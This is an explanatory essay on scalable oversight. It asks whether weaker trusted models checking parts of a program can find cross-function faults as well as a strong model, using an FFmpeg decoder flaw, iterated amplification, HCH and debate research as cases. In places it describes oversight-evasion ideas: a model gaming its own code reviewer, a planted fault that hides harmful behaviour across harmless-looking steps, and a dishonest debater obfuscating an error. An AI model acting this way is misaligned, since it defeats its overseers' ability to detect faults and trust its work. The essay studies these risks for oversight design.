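# Can Weaker Models Working on Parts Match a Strong Model at Finding Whole-System Faults?

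## The question, its terms and a two-function example

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The supervisor is usually a weaker AI system, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the term that way. One family of proposals splits a large checking task into pieces, gives the pieces to weaker models and combines their answers. This works well enough for a wrong sum or a misspelt name, because the error is inside one piece. A fault that exists only because of how the pieces fit together is harder to find. Can weaker models that each read one part find such faults as well as one strong model that reads everything?

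### Why give the work to a weaker model

Much of the pressure comes from AI systems writing code faster than people can read it. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a program) a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) anticipates models that produce millions of lines too complicated for people to understand. Adding human reviewers would not fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* points out that experts disagree on hard questions and that human overseers make systematic mistakes, which a clever enough model can learn to exploit.

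So models are used to check models, a practice that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) already calls a default instrument of AI oversight. The obvious checker is the strongest model available. OpenAI did roughly that when it used the same underlying model to generate code and to review it. However, any blind spot or bad intention in that model is then present in both the generator and the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to game its own review, but they have only indirect measures. Authors revised their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on AI-written changes and 53% of its comments on human-written ones, which the team interprets as no great loss of effectiveness so far.

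One way around this is to use a trusted model, one that its users are confident will not deliberately mislead them, often because it is too weak to do so successfully. Engels and colleagues study a process in which trusted models oversee a stronger untrusted model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one.

A trusted model may still be bad at the job, though. Anthropic warns that a weak monitor may fail to spot the vulnerabilities in a stronger model's code. How strong a checker needs to be seems to depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared checkers on three sets of questions, two of which gave different results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family checked answers as well as a much stronger model did. On TriviaQA, where the answers are open-ended,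 the stronger checker helped. Neither test closely resembles reading a large program.

Giving weaker models only parts of a task is an attempt to make up for their weakness. Language models become less reliable as their input gets longer, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses this observation to justify splitting a task as finely as possible. A model that can't follow a whole program may still read one function well. The same paper acknowledges that a task split into *s* separate calls can go wrong in *s* places. If each of 100 steps comes out right 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all 100 come out right only about 37% of the time. Anyone who splits a task therefore needs a way to catch errors as they arise.

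*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company running a scalable oversight protocol in production. OpenAI's reviewer uses a simpler setup, with one capable model that has access to the whole code repository.

### Decomposition, aggregator, interaction fault

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, solving each without seeing the whole, and combining the answers. Factored cognition is the broader idea that hard reasoning in general can be done this way. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, the non-profit group that developed the idea, describes "many small and mostly independent tasks". Much depends on how independent the tasks are.

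The aggregator is the person, model or ordinary program that combines the workers' answers. For local errors, it has to do little more than collect what the workers found. To find faults between parts, it has to reason from the workers' reports, and it has no basis for doing so if no report mentions the detail that matters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with a safety assessment assembled from many research results. The results share assumptions and methods, so an aggregator that treats them as independent evidence can reach a badly overconfident verdict even if every result is correct.

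An interaction fault is one that appears when parts are combined but not when any part is judged alone. Both programs and contracts can have them. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted one in a licence agreement. One section caps an indemnity at 200% and a distant section exempts data breaches from any cap, though a lawyer could approve either section on its own.

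Whether a fault counts as an interaction fault depends on how the system is divided. If one worker gets both of those sections, the contradiction becomes an ordinary local error. Handing out every pair of parts as well as every part would take a lot of work, since a program with 1,000 functions has 499,500 pairs, and it could still miss a fault that needs three functions to appear.

### A count that may be zero

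FFmpeg is an open-source library for decoding video, sound and images. In December 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *CVE-2015-8662 Detail*, a record of a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format. According to the record, versions before 2.8.4 did not check a count before decoding, so a malformed image could make the program read outside an array and crash, or possibly do worse. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) prints the two functions involved.

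JPEG 2000 can store a picture as a series of increasingly coarse versions, each half the width and height of the one before. The decoder stores the number of halvings in the variable `ndeclevels`. The function `ff_dwt_decode` checks which variant of the format the picture uses and calls the matching routine. It passes that routine a record containing `ndeclevels` but doesn't use the value itself.

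One of the routines it calls, `dwt_decode53`, begins by fetching a line length from a table with one entry per halving:

`int w = s->linelen[s->ndeclevels - 1][0];`

The C language numbers table entries from zero, so the last entry's number is the count minus one. In a table of three entries, the last is number 2. If the count is zero, the subtraction gives −1. No such entry exists, but C does not stop the program from reading whatever lies in memory just before the table.

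Two workers would each see only one of these functions. `dwt_decode53` works correctly for any count of one or more. Its code doesn't show whether a caller can pass zero, and functions often rely on their callers to rule out such values. `ff_dwt_decode` only picks a routine and calls it. Li and colleagues say that whether `ff_dwt_decode` is vulnerable depends on whether the line is present in `dwt_decode53`.

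The zero had even passed an earlier check. Two years before, a logged change, *jpeg2000* (Niedermayer, 2013), made the decoder reject any picture with fewer than one size to decode. There is always one more size than there are halvings, as a comment in another logged change, FFmpeg's *jpeg2000*, explains. That change also shows the decoder reading the number from the image file. After the 2013 check, the code subtracts one from the number of sizes and uses the result as the number of halvings. A picture with a single size correctly passes the check and gives a count of zero halvings, so someone who reviewed only the check would find it sound.

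The three-line patch makes `ff_dwt_decode` first check whether the count is zero and, if so, immediately return the same value it returns after a normal decoding. The patch thus treats zero as valid input that needs no decoding. The check could equally have gone into `dwt_decode53`, because the fault was a mismatch between what one function might supply and what the other required.

Li and colleagues call a vulnerability interprocedural when the statement that triggers the failure depends on the statement that needs the patch and the two are in different functions. About a quarter of the 769 vulnerabilities in their collection are interprocedural.

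### What "match" has to mean

A worker that flagged every unguarded subtraction in an array index would catch the FFmpeg flaw without understanding it, but it would also flag many harmless lines. A checker's detection rate, the share of real faults it flags, is therefore of little use without its false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases it wrongly flags.

Li and colleagues tested five trained models that read one function at a time, and tuned each to miss exactly 20% of the functions that needed a patch. All five therefore found 80% of the faults, but they also wrongly flagged between 76% and 82% of the functions that counted as sound. Flagging four functions in five at random would have done about as well. The test was hard because the sound functions included repaired versions of the faulty ones, and far more capable language models have since appeared.

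To match a strong model, weak models working on parts must therefore detect interaction faults at a similar rate, with a tolerable false-alarm rate and at a stated cost. The comparison covers only interaction faults because local faults can dominate the overall detection rate. If nine faults in ten are local, a scheme that finds 90% of the local faults and no interaction faults still detects 81% of all faults.

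Splitting a program also creates more chances for false alarms, because each part can produce one. Suppose 50 workers each check one part and independently raise a false alarm on 2% of sound parts. About 64% of sound programs would then get at least one false alarm.

How many are tolerable depends on what it costs to follow them up. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of reporting a finding:

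P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting a real fault prevents 100 units of harm, verifying a finding uses up 5 and a false alarm does 10. A finding is then worth reporting once it has about a 14% chance of being right, and the threshold is lower for a more harmful fault. OpenAI's team chose to give up some detections in its deployed reviewer, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool, but it accepts oversensitive checks during training, where no person has to read the alarms. The same scheme could therefore be good enough in one of these settings and useless in the other.

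The comparison has to account for computing budget because more computing improves accuracy. When the team varied the reviewer's budget on a set of known problems, even a small budget caught a large share of the severe ones, and extra budget mostly reduced false alarms. If many cheap models get many attempts each and a strong model gets one quick look, the comparison is partly between budgets.

### Three comparisons that look alike

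A claim that "decomposition works" may rest on any of several comparisons. Suppose four arrangements, at equal cost and with equal false-alarm rates, found these shares of a program's interaction faults (the figures are invented).

| | Reads the whole | Works on parts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 45% |
| Strong model | 80% | 50% |

The weak model finds more than twice as much when it works on parts as when it reads the whole, so splitting looks like a success by that comparison. This is useful to anyone who has only the weak model, but it doesn't show whether the scheme could replace a strong one.

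The same scheme falls far short of the strong model reading the whole, with 45% against 80%, and this is the comparison that matters for replacing a strong reader. The shortfall can be expressed as the "performance gap recovered", a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that Anthropic used in its study of automated researchers. The measure is 0 when the scheme does no better than the weak model and 1 when it matches the strong model. Burns and colleagues devised it to measure how much a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, but the same fraction can be calculated here as (45 − 20) / (80 − 20), or about 0.42.

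In the invented case, the weak models score within five points of the strong model when all of them work on parts. The gap is small because splitting the system has already lowered the strong model's score by 30 points. A reader who saw only the small gap would miss that drop and might conclude that model strength hardly matters.

Fukui ran an experiment that isolated the effect of splitting a document by keeping the model fixed. Either one copy of Claude Opus 4.7 read the whole document, or five copies read separate sections and a further step merged their reviews. In a re-run that corrected mislabelled assignments in the original set-up, detection of planted contradictions fell from 87.5% with one copy to 15.0% with five. This was a severe form of decomposition, because the five copies were given no indication that the others existed, so nothing prompted them to record information another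 copy might need. Since both conditions used the same model, the result cannot show how weaker models working on parts would compare with a stronger one reading the whole.

Three positions on the larger question have support. Optimists hold that splitting can match a strong reader, because enough small contributions from workers who never see the whole problem can add up to a solution. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session on AI safety, presents this as the central hypothesis of factored cognition. Sceptics answer that some problems can't be split, because the difficulty lies in how the parts relate, and workers who each see only one part can't see that relation. The third position is that success depends on how the parts interact. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for software that coordinates several models, therefore splits a problem only when the subproblems are independent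 or cleanly ordered and each answer can be checked.

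## The case that weak models working on parts can match a strong one

The optimistic position began with a problem in training. Developers can train an AI system only on tasks that someone can demonstrate or judge, and no single person can do either for a task such as securing a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way round this, which they called iterated amplification. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a weaker AI, and the AI then learns from the result. One round goes as follows:

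1. The person receives a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the AI answers the smaller question. The person reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. The person answers the original question in the light of these answers.
4. The AI trains on the original question and the final answer, so that it learns to produce alone what took the whole team.

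At the start the AI answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone. The AI soon learns to copy the answers that the person can give unaided. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by delegating the easy ones to the AI, and the AI learns those answers too. If all goes well, the trained AI approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

The key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of the AI to do better than one copy. Christiano and his co-authors think this is likely because even a team that does only 10% better than one copy gives the AI something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another if the task doesn't allow them to work side by side. Human organisations often outdo individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies of an AI would not have.

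The assumption compares a team of weak workers with one weak worker. The method then produces a strong model by repeating the training step, and the finished model no longer splits problems into parts. It may learn to treat a problem as a whole, which Christiano and colleagues regard as an advantage because solving pieces independently "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically". An oversight scheme that keeps its models weak in order to trust them can't train them into a strong model this way, so the team of weak models must itself be good enough.

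### A tree of short-lived workers

Christiano calls the idealised team HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as the person would if they had such a machine. Each imagined copy of the person can therefore consult further copies, without end. *AGISF Week 4* presents HCH as the limit of recursive delegation, in which every assistant acts like a manager and passes sub-questions to more assistants.

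Ought illustrated the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question from a field of physics they have never heard of, and will probably fail. Suppose this person can hand out tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, and each copy can hand out tasks to 100 more. Each worker still has only 15 minutes, but together the 10,101 workers put in about 2,500 hours. One more level of copies brings the total to about 250,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work.

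Proponents expect the tree to outperform any single worker because its total effort can grow without limit, while each worker only has to split a question, answer a very small one or combine a few answers. *AGISF Week 4* raises the possibility of a "threshold of universality", a level of ability above which workers arranged in this way could do any task. Ought also values the explicit steps because it expects people to find them easier to supervise than a system trained only on final results.

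Christiano and colleagues discuss the question of what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document, a case close to checking a program. Answering the question requires understanding the whole document, but they suggest that a person may be able to split the question without that understanding, by looking at small parts of the document as needed.

The FFmpeg flaw shows how this might work. A worker that reads `dwt_decode53` notices the subtraction and asks for the smallest count a caller can supply. A second worker reads `ff_dwt_decode`, sees that it passes the count along unchanged, and asks where the count comes from. A third reads the code that loads the image and reports that a picture with a single size gives a count of zero. Once the first worker receives these answers, it can report the flaw, though no worker has read the whole decoder.

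So a chain of local questions may still find an interaction fault, though the five isolated copies in Fukui's experiment could not form one. But the chain starts only if the first worker thinks the count is worth asking about, and a large program contains many thousands of values that someone could ask about. On this point, Christiano and colleagues write that the person can "hopefully" find pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts of the material.

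### The hypothesis stated exactly

*Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduces a series of online posts that formalizes the idea. The basic unit is an explanation, which for a claim *s* is a list of sub-claims *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ followed by the claim that they together imply *s*. Because the list includes this last claim, anyone who disputes *s* must dispute something on the list. A claim's difficulty is how hard a particular person would find it to verify. A claim that is too difficult needs its own explanation, and the explanations form a tree.

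For the FFmpeg flaw, a good explanation of the false claim that the code is safe would look like this:

- *s*: When `ff_dwt_decode` calls `dwt_decode53`, the program never reads before the start of the table.
- *s*₁: `dwt_decode53` never reads before the start of the table if the count is at least one.
- *s*₂: `ff_dwt_decode` never passes a count below one.
- *s*₃: *s*₁ and *s*₂ together imply *s*.

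The interaction fault has become an ordinary false statement, *s*₂, and a worker who traces the count can discover that it is false. A worse explanation would offer the statements "`dwt_decode53` is sound on its own" and "`ff_dwt_decode` is sound on its own". A reviewer could reasonably accept both, which leaves the error in the claim that they jointly imply *s*. Checking that claim requires thinking about both functions at once, so the split would not reduce the work.

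The hypothesis has two versions, which differ in who finds the explanations. The first concerns debate, in which one AI defends an answer, an opponent picks sub-claims to challenge, and a person judges only the final sub-claim. It holds that every question has a tree that supports the correct answer and whose end points the judge can all verify. The second holds that HCH returns the correct answer to every question.

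The debate version needs only that a good tree exists, since very capable debaters can look for it. In HCH, the workers must find it themselves before they know the answer. Suppose a claim has 10,000 possible explanations, only one of which is simple enough to use. A worker with time to try 100 at random will find it 1% of the time. A larger tree lets workers try more explanations, but a good split can still be hard to find.

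*Intuition*, a later post in the series, points out that debate and HCH each contain one step that nobody can split further. In debate, that step is judging the last claim, and in HCH, it is solving a problem once its sub-questions have been answered.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) assumes by definition that good splits exist. It deals only with problems that have a "one-step aggregator", a fixed procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed split. If the procedure accepts a split and is given correct answers to its parts, it must return the correct answer to the original problem. When each problem splits into *q* parts and the splitting goes *d* levels deep, checking every end point takes *q*^*d* queries, which is a million for ten parts and six levels. The paper therefore looks for debates that can skip most of the tree. Applied to fault-finding, the definition gives the optimists'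 claim a precise condition, that correct answers about the parts must always be enough to determine whether the whole is sound.

### Early tests

Christiano and colleagues tried their training method on five small computational tasks, one of which bears on interaction faults. In that task, the AI had to give the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, which depends on how the links fit together. The splitting procedure asked for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there, and added one. The procedure could inspect the network only by asking about a single link or a neighbouring point. The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as when trained directly on correct answers.

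Learning to imitate the splitting took only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure per task, compared with tens of millions of examples for direct training. However, the researchers wrote a program by hand to do the splitting in place of a person. They say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

In Ought's relay programming experiment, people collaborated on mathematical programming puzzles in the style of the website Project Euler. In another set of experiments, participants evaluated structured arguments for claims about film reviews, one step at a time. Both tested splitting work between people on problems much smaller than a large program.

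In the first large test, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. A fixed program cut each book into chunks, and the model summarised each chunk, then summarised the summaries until one remained. The program also gave the model its summaries of earlier passages for some context.

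Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 more than 5% of the time and a 5 more than 15% of the time. The human summaries sometimes scored no higher than that, but on average they were significantly better. Since the people had read the whole book, this compares a weak model working on parts with a strong reader of the whole.

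Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower in the ratings than the model's work on any individual step, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. Some mistakes came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model took a request for the heroine's hand as a marriage proposal, but the wider chapter shows that the request was for a dance. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which many small details suggest a growing love or resentment but each is too minor to include in a chapter summary. They conclude that splitting "could be fundamentally limiting", although a learned way of splitting might fix some of the problems.

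EleutherAI, an open AI research group, tested GPT-3 on two sets of arithmetic problems that it could rarely solve in one go. In the first, the model worked through nested brackets from the inside out, writing down each step. In the second, each function called the one below it several times, and GPT-3 itself listed the sub-problems and combined the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

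| Depth of nesting | Brackets, in steps | Brackets, directly | Functions, split | Functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Working in steps multiplied the model's accuracy, but not by enough to offset the increasing difficulty. With three levels of branching, the split version was right less than 1% of the time. EleutherAI then gave GPT-3 five-option multiple-choice word problems. It scored between 21% and 22%, compared with 20% for guessing, even when the prompt included worked solutions. EleutherAI suspects that the conceptual leap from the words to the right calculations was too large. The arithmetic prompts had included a method for splitting the problem, but no single method fitted every word problem.

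These tests compare a weak model with itself. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) did the same with a stronger model, comparing ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of splitting a question. In one, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them within a single response. In the other, the factored form, it answered each sub-question separately. The factored form gave the least accurate answers but the most faithful reasoning, meaning that the written steps best reflected how the model reached its answer.

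The study covered one model and four sets of questions, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other models or questions. But isolation made the reasoning easier to trust and the answers less often correct, which is awkward for anyone who wants both trust and accuracy.

### A million steps without an error

The strongest demonstration so far is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a November 2025 paper by a team led by Elliot Meyerson at the technology company Cognizant. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When asked to write out the entire solution, the leading models of the time usually succeeded with five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that.

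Meyerson's team used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of all the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call. The system discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, because preliminary tests had linked both problems to confused reasoning.

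The system also took a vote on every move. It kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is independently right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

The chance of getting all *s* steps right is this number raised to the power *s*. If each vote is right 99% of the time, a million correct moves in a row are practically impossible without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need only a few more votes per step than short ones.

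The team used a lead of three because gpt-4.1-mini made far fewer errors than in this example, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Once the pieces were small enough, small models were about as reliable on individual moves as more advanced reasoning models. The weak models working on parts also did far better than strong models that had to produce the whole solution at once.

The team, however, decided in advance how to split the task into steps, and every prompt contained a simple rule for choosing the next move. The paper separates "insight", working out how to solve a problem, from "execution", carrying out the plan, and it tests only execution. It leaves open whether some important problems have no suitable split, or have one that would take too much computing to find.

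The puzzle also suits isolated workers because each one sees the position of every disk, so nothing outside the prompt could change the right answer. A reviewer who has only `dwt_decode53` lacks a fact that decides whether the program is safe. Voting removes random mistakes but can't supply that fact, and a hundred reviewers who all lack it could agree that the function is sound.

Even when the prompt contains all the necessary information, voting fails if a model makes the same mistake every time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the one-step method to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but on puzzles with 12 or more pieces a side there were a few it got wrong more than half the time. It tended to miscount long runs of identical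 pieces.

Under the voting formula, if a model is right 40% of the time on a hard step, the correct answer wins the vote only 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three, and less than 2% when it needs a lead of ten, so more votes make the result worse. The difficulty of the hardest step mattered more than the length of the task. The one-step method failed beyond 11 pieces a side, while the same kind of method had completed a million easier steps in the Towers of Hanoi.

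Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini to solve the puzzle with 13 pieces a side by giving it back some of the context. When votes disagreed, the model predicted the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system compared the predictions where they overlapped. This took about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for one-step voting. Different models also failed on largely different steps, so a mix of models might do better than copies of one.

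Two recent systems let the models decide how to split the task. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson's team had gpt-4.1-mini break multiplication problems into simpler ones and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has a standard method that any model will have seen many times, so this was an easy test of whether a model can find a split.

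*QED* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs, addresses the risk that the first split of a problem may be bad. One model draws up a plan of intermediate claims and records which depend on which. If the proof fails, the system can revise the proof, revise the plan or start again with a new one, and it gives the planner the reasons earlier plans failed. *QED* therefore automates the search for a good split, but it does not limit its workers to separate parts, because a single model writes the complete proof once the plan is made.

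## The case that some whole-system problems cannot be split

The optimists' case requires that a good way to split the problem exists and that the workers can find it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 online post that people often can't find one, and that anyone who has worked at an ordinary company has seen the evidence. The post was deliberately one-sided, and he warned readers that his considered opinions were milder.

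### Evidence from human organisations

Wentworth calls HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, an infinite bureaucracy. He blames the failures of bureaucracies on too little coordination and too few good interfaces, meaning workable ways for one group to get what it needs from another without learning everything the other knows. He doesn't think removing office politics would save HCH, because most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, and their organisations still do badly.

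Wentworth's experimental evidence comes from Ought's relay programming puzzles. Each participant had about five minutes to work on a puzzle and leave notes in a shared document for the next person. One participant told Wentworth that people spent their five minutes catching up, repeated each other's work and rarely built on it. Eventually somebody would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in five minutes, and it was usually the same person. Wentworth says that Ought's write-up basically agrees.

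A puzzle that one person can solve in five minutes doesn't need to be split, so the experiment mainly shows how inefficient it is to hand over a half-finished train of thought. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long on one hard puzzle as he would take alone. He later said that he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

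Wentworth's everyday examples are closer to interaction faults. He expects a business owner who knows contract law to write a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, and he has seen the same thing with a product designer who can program. A clause can be legally sound and follow the owner's instructions as the lawyer understood them, yet defeat the owner's purpose in making the deal. To notice this, someone has to know both that purpose and the law.

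A reader with long experience of design teams agreed, writing that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. The best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, which someone who knows only about lasers is unlikely to suggest.

Wentworth accepts that many problems split well. Assembly lines and competitive markets depend on such splitting, and he is more hopeful about it in mathematics than in anything that touches the real world. But he argues that a plan that relies on splitting to solve AI alignment would fail if it included even one subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial. If a plan had 300 subproblems, each with an independent 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them would split well is about 5%.

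Fault-finding can still partly succeed when an interaction cannot be split, because the workers may miss one fault but can still report the others. The argument applies fully only when someone wants to establish that a system has no serious faults, since a single missed interaction can make that conclusion false. A comparison of detection rates depends on how many interaction faults cannot be split, and Wentworth's examples don't show how many there are.

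### Workers who share a goal and cost little

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, replied that employees, unlike the workers in HCH, have different interests even when they mean well, and are expensive, so organisations economise on them. If coordinators cost almost nothing, coordination may no longer be scarce. Dai was drawing on economic theories of why firms exist, in which most inefficiency would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

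Wentworth had studied the same theories but drew a different lesson. A price gives people a motive to economise, but it also shows them how much something costs somebody else, which they need to know even when they share a goal. Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates had spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed that each would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection. They trusted each other to be honest, but pricing the risk still saved them most of the negotiation.

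Wentworth added that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though hardly anyone was playing politics. As for cost, he would expect organisations to spend most of their budgets on coordinators if hiring more of them kept helping, but most don't. He admitted that this argument is weaker if managers avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence, as they may.

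Dai thought that Wentworth still hadn't explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough, although Dai was sceptical of HCH too. The FFmpeg flaw suggests a possible explanation. A worker that reads `ff_dwt_decode` has no motive to conceal that the function passes the count along unchecked, but it may leave this out because nothing in the function shows that anyone needs to know. A shared goal doesn't help there. With free labour, the worker could list everything about the function that might matter, but then someone has to read the lists from every function, which could be as hard as reading the original program.

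Shah argued that another difference is that designers can work out an elaborate protocol once if one AI model fills every position, whereas a company has to teach a protocol to each employee. A protocol for code review could, for example, require every worker to report the range of values that its function may pass on. Wentworth agreed, but thought that if so much depended on this difference, proposals should make it more central and researchers should test it on people.

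### Errors that spread because they persuade

A large tree of workers may also spread mistakes. Wentworth imagines a worker near the bottom who ignores the assigned question and replies, with a striking argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The worker above is impressed and passes it on. Each level selects the messages that seem most worth passing on, whether or not they are true. The message that reaches the top could therefore be one of the most persuasive errors in the tree, even if every worker is honest. People also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which makes the answers more persuasive.

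More workers produce more such errors. In Ought's thought experiment with 10,101 workers, if one worker in a thousand returned a false but gripping answer, about ten such answers would compete for attention. In code review, such an answer might be a frightening false alarm or a confident assurance that another part of the program rules out the danger.

One participant suggested letting the workers run experiments, and Wentworth said this would make him a lot more optimistic. Software is well suited to this, because a reviewer who suspects a crash can often run the program to check. But such a check won't help with a fault that nobody has suspected.

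### When no worker understands the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related doubt in 2018 in a written exchange with Paul Christiano about iterated amplification. Christiano had described to him an organisation of people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another, with nobody having the overall picture.

Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules to answer Chinese messages. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but the person inside still couldn't use it to order a meal they would like. Similarly, well-meaning workers can't steer a plan that none of them understands. Good intentions are not compositional, meaning that the whole can lack them even when every part has them. For the same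 reason, a scheme built from trusted models does not automatically give a trustworthy verdict.

Christiano replied that his argument had never depended on good parts making a good whole. He thinks harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, such as training a system to achieve some result by any means that works. He planned to start with weak agents that don't optimise in this way and combine them without introducing such optimisation. This answers the worry about bad aims, but it doesn't show that the combined system will detect everything it needs to.

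Yudkowsky also doubted that such a team could be clever enough. He imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their one day, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires advanced calculus. He could imagine them doing so only by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program that contained the understanding they lacked, in which case their good intentions would again have no influence on the result.

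Christiano thought they disagreed about how far intellectual work can be divided, and he proposed finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. He conceded that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. But he expected that even people with little time each would eventually reach good enough answers.

A further objection applies directly to checking code. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's cube. Anyone can run the program to confirm that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to rule out other behavior, such as using the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. Each use of memory could look harmless on its own, so this would be an interaction fault that someone had planted.

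Christiano's answer was a smarter overseer with access to the inner workings of the model it checks, and ways to find situations where the model might behave badly. He considered both hard to achieve and hoped to get the smarter overseer through repeated amplification. A scheme limited to weak trusted models would have no such overseer.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed more closely about slowdown. When Yudkowsky objected to a scheme that would run a million AI systems against each other, Christiano accepted that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and added that even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal.

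### A flaw that nobody can locate

An error in an argument can be hard to find even when the argument comes with a complete tree of steps that a person could check one by one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and the judge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

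The debater can introduce the error without planning it. They choose a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeat the process. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument therefore almost certainly contains an error, though the debater doesn't know which sub-claim is false.

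Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Standard tests can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. A judge might see through this argument, because factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. Barnes and Christiano found no similar clue in the physics debates.

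The judge hears much the same thing whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One side says each step is very likely right, and the other says there are so many steps that one could be wrong. If an argument for a program's safety has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, small doubts about each step multiply and can make the whole argument doubtful.

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 1,000 are right |
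|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99% |

In an argument with 1,000 steps, a judge who can't tell whether each step is 99.9% or 99.999% likely to be right can't tell whether the whole argument is probably wrong or almost certainly right. In the physics debates, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. Spot checks don't help much either, because a judge who checks 50 of the 1,000 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding a single wrong one.

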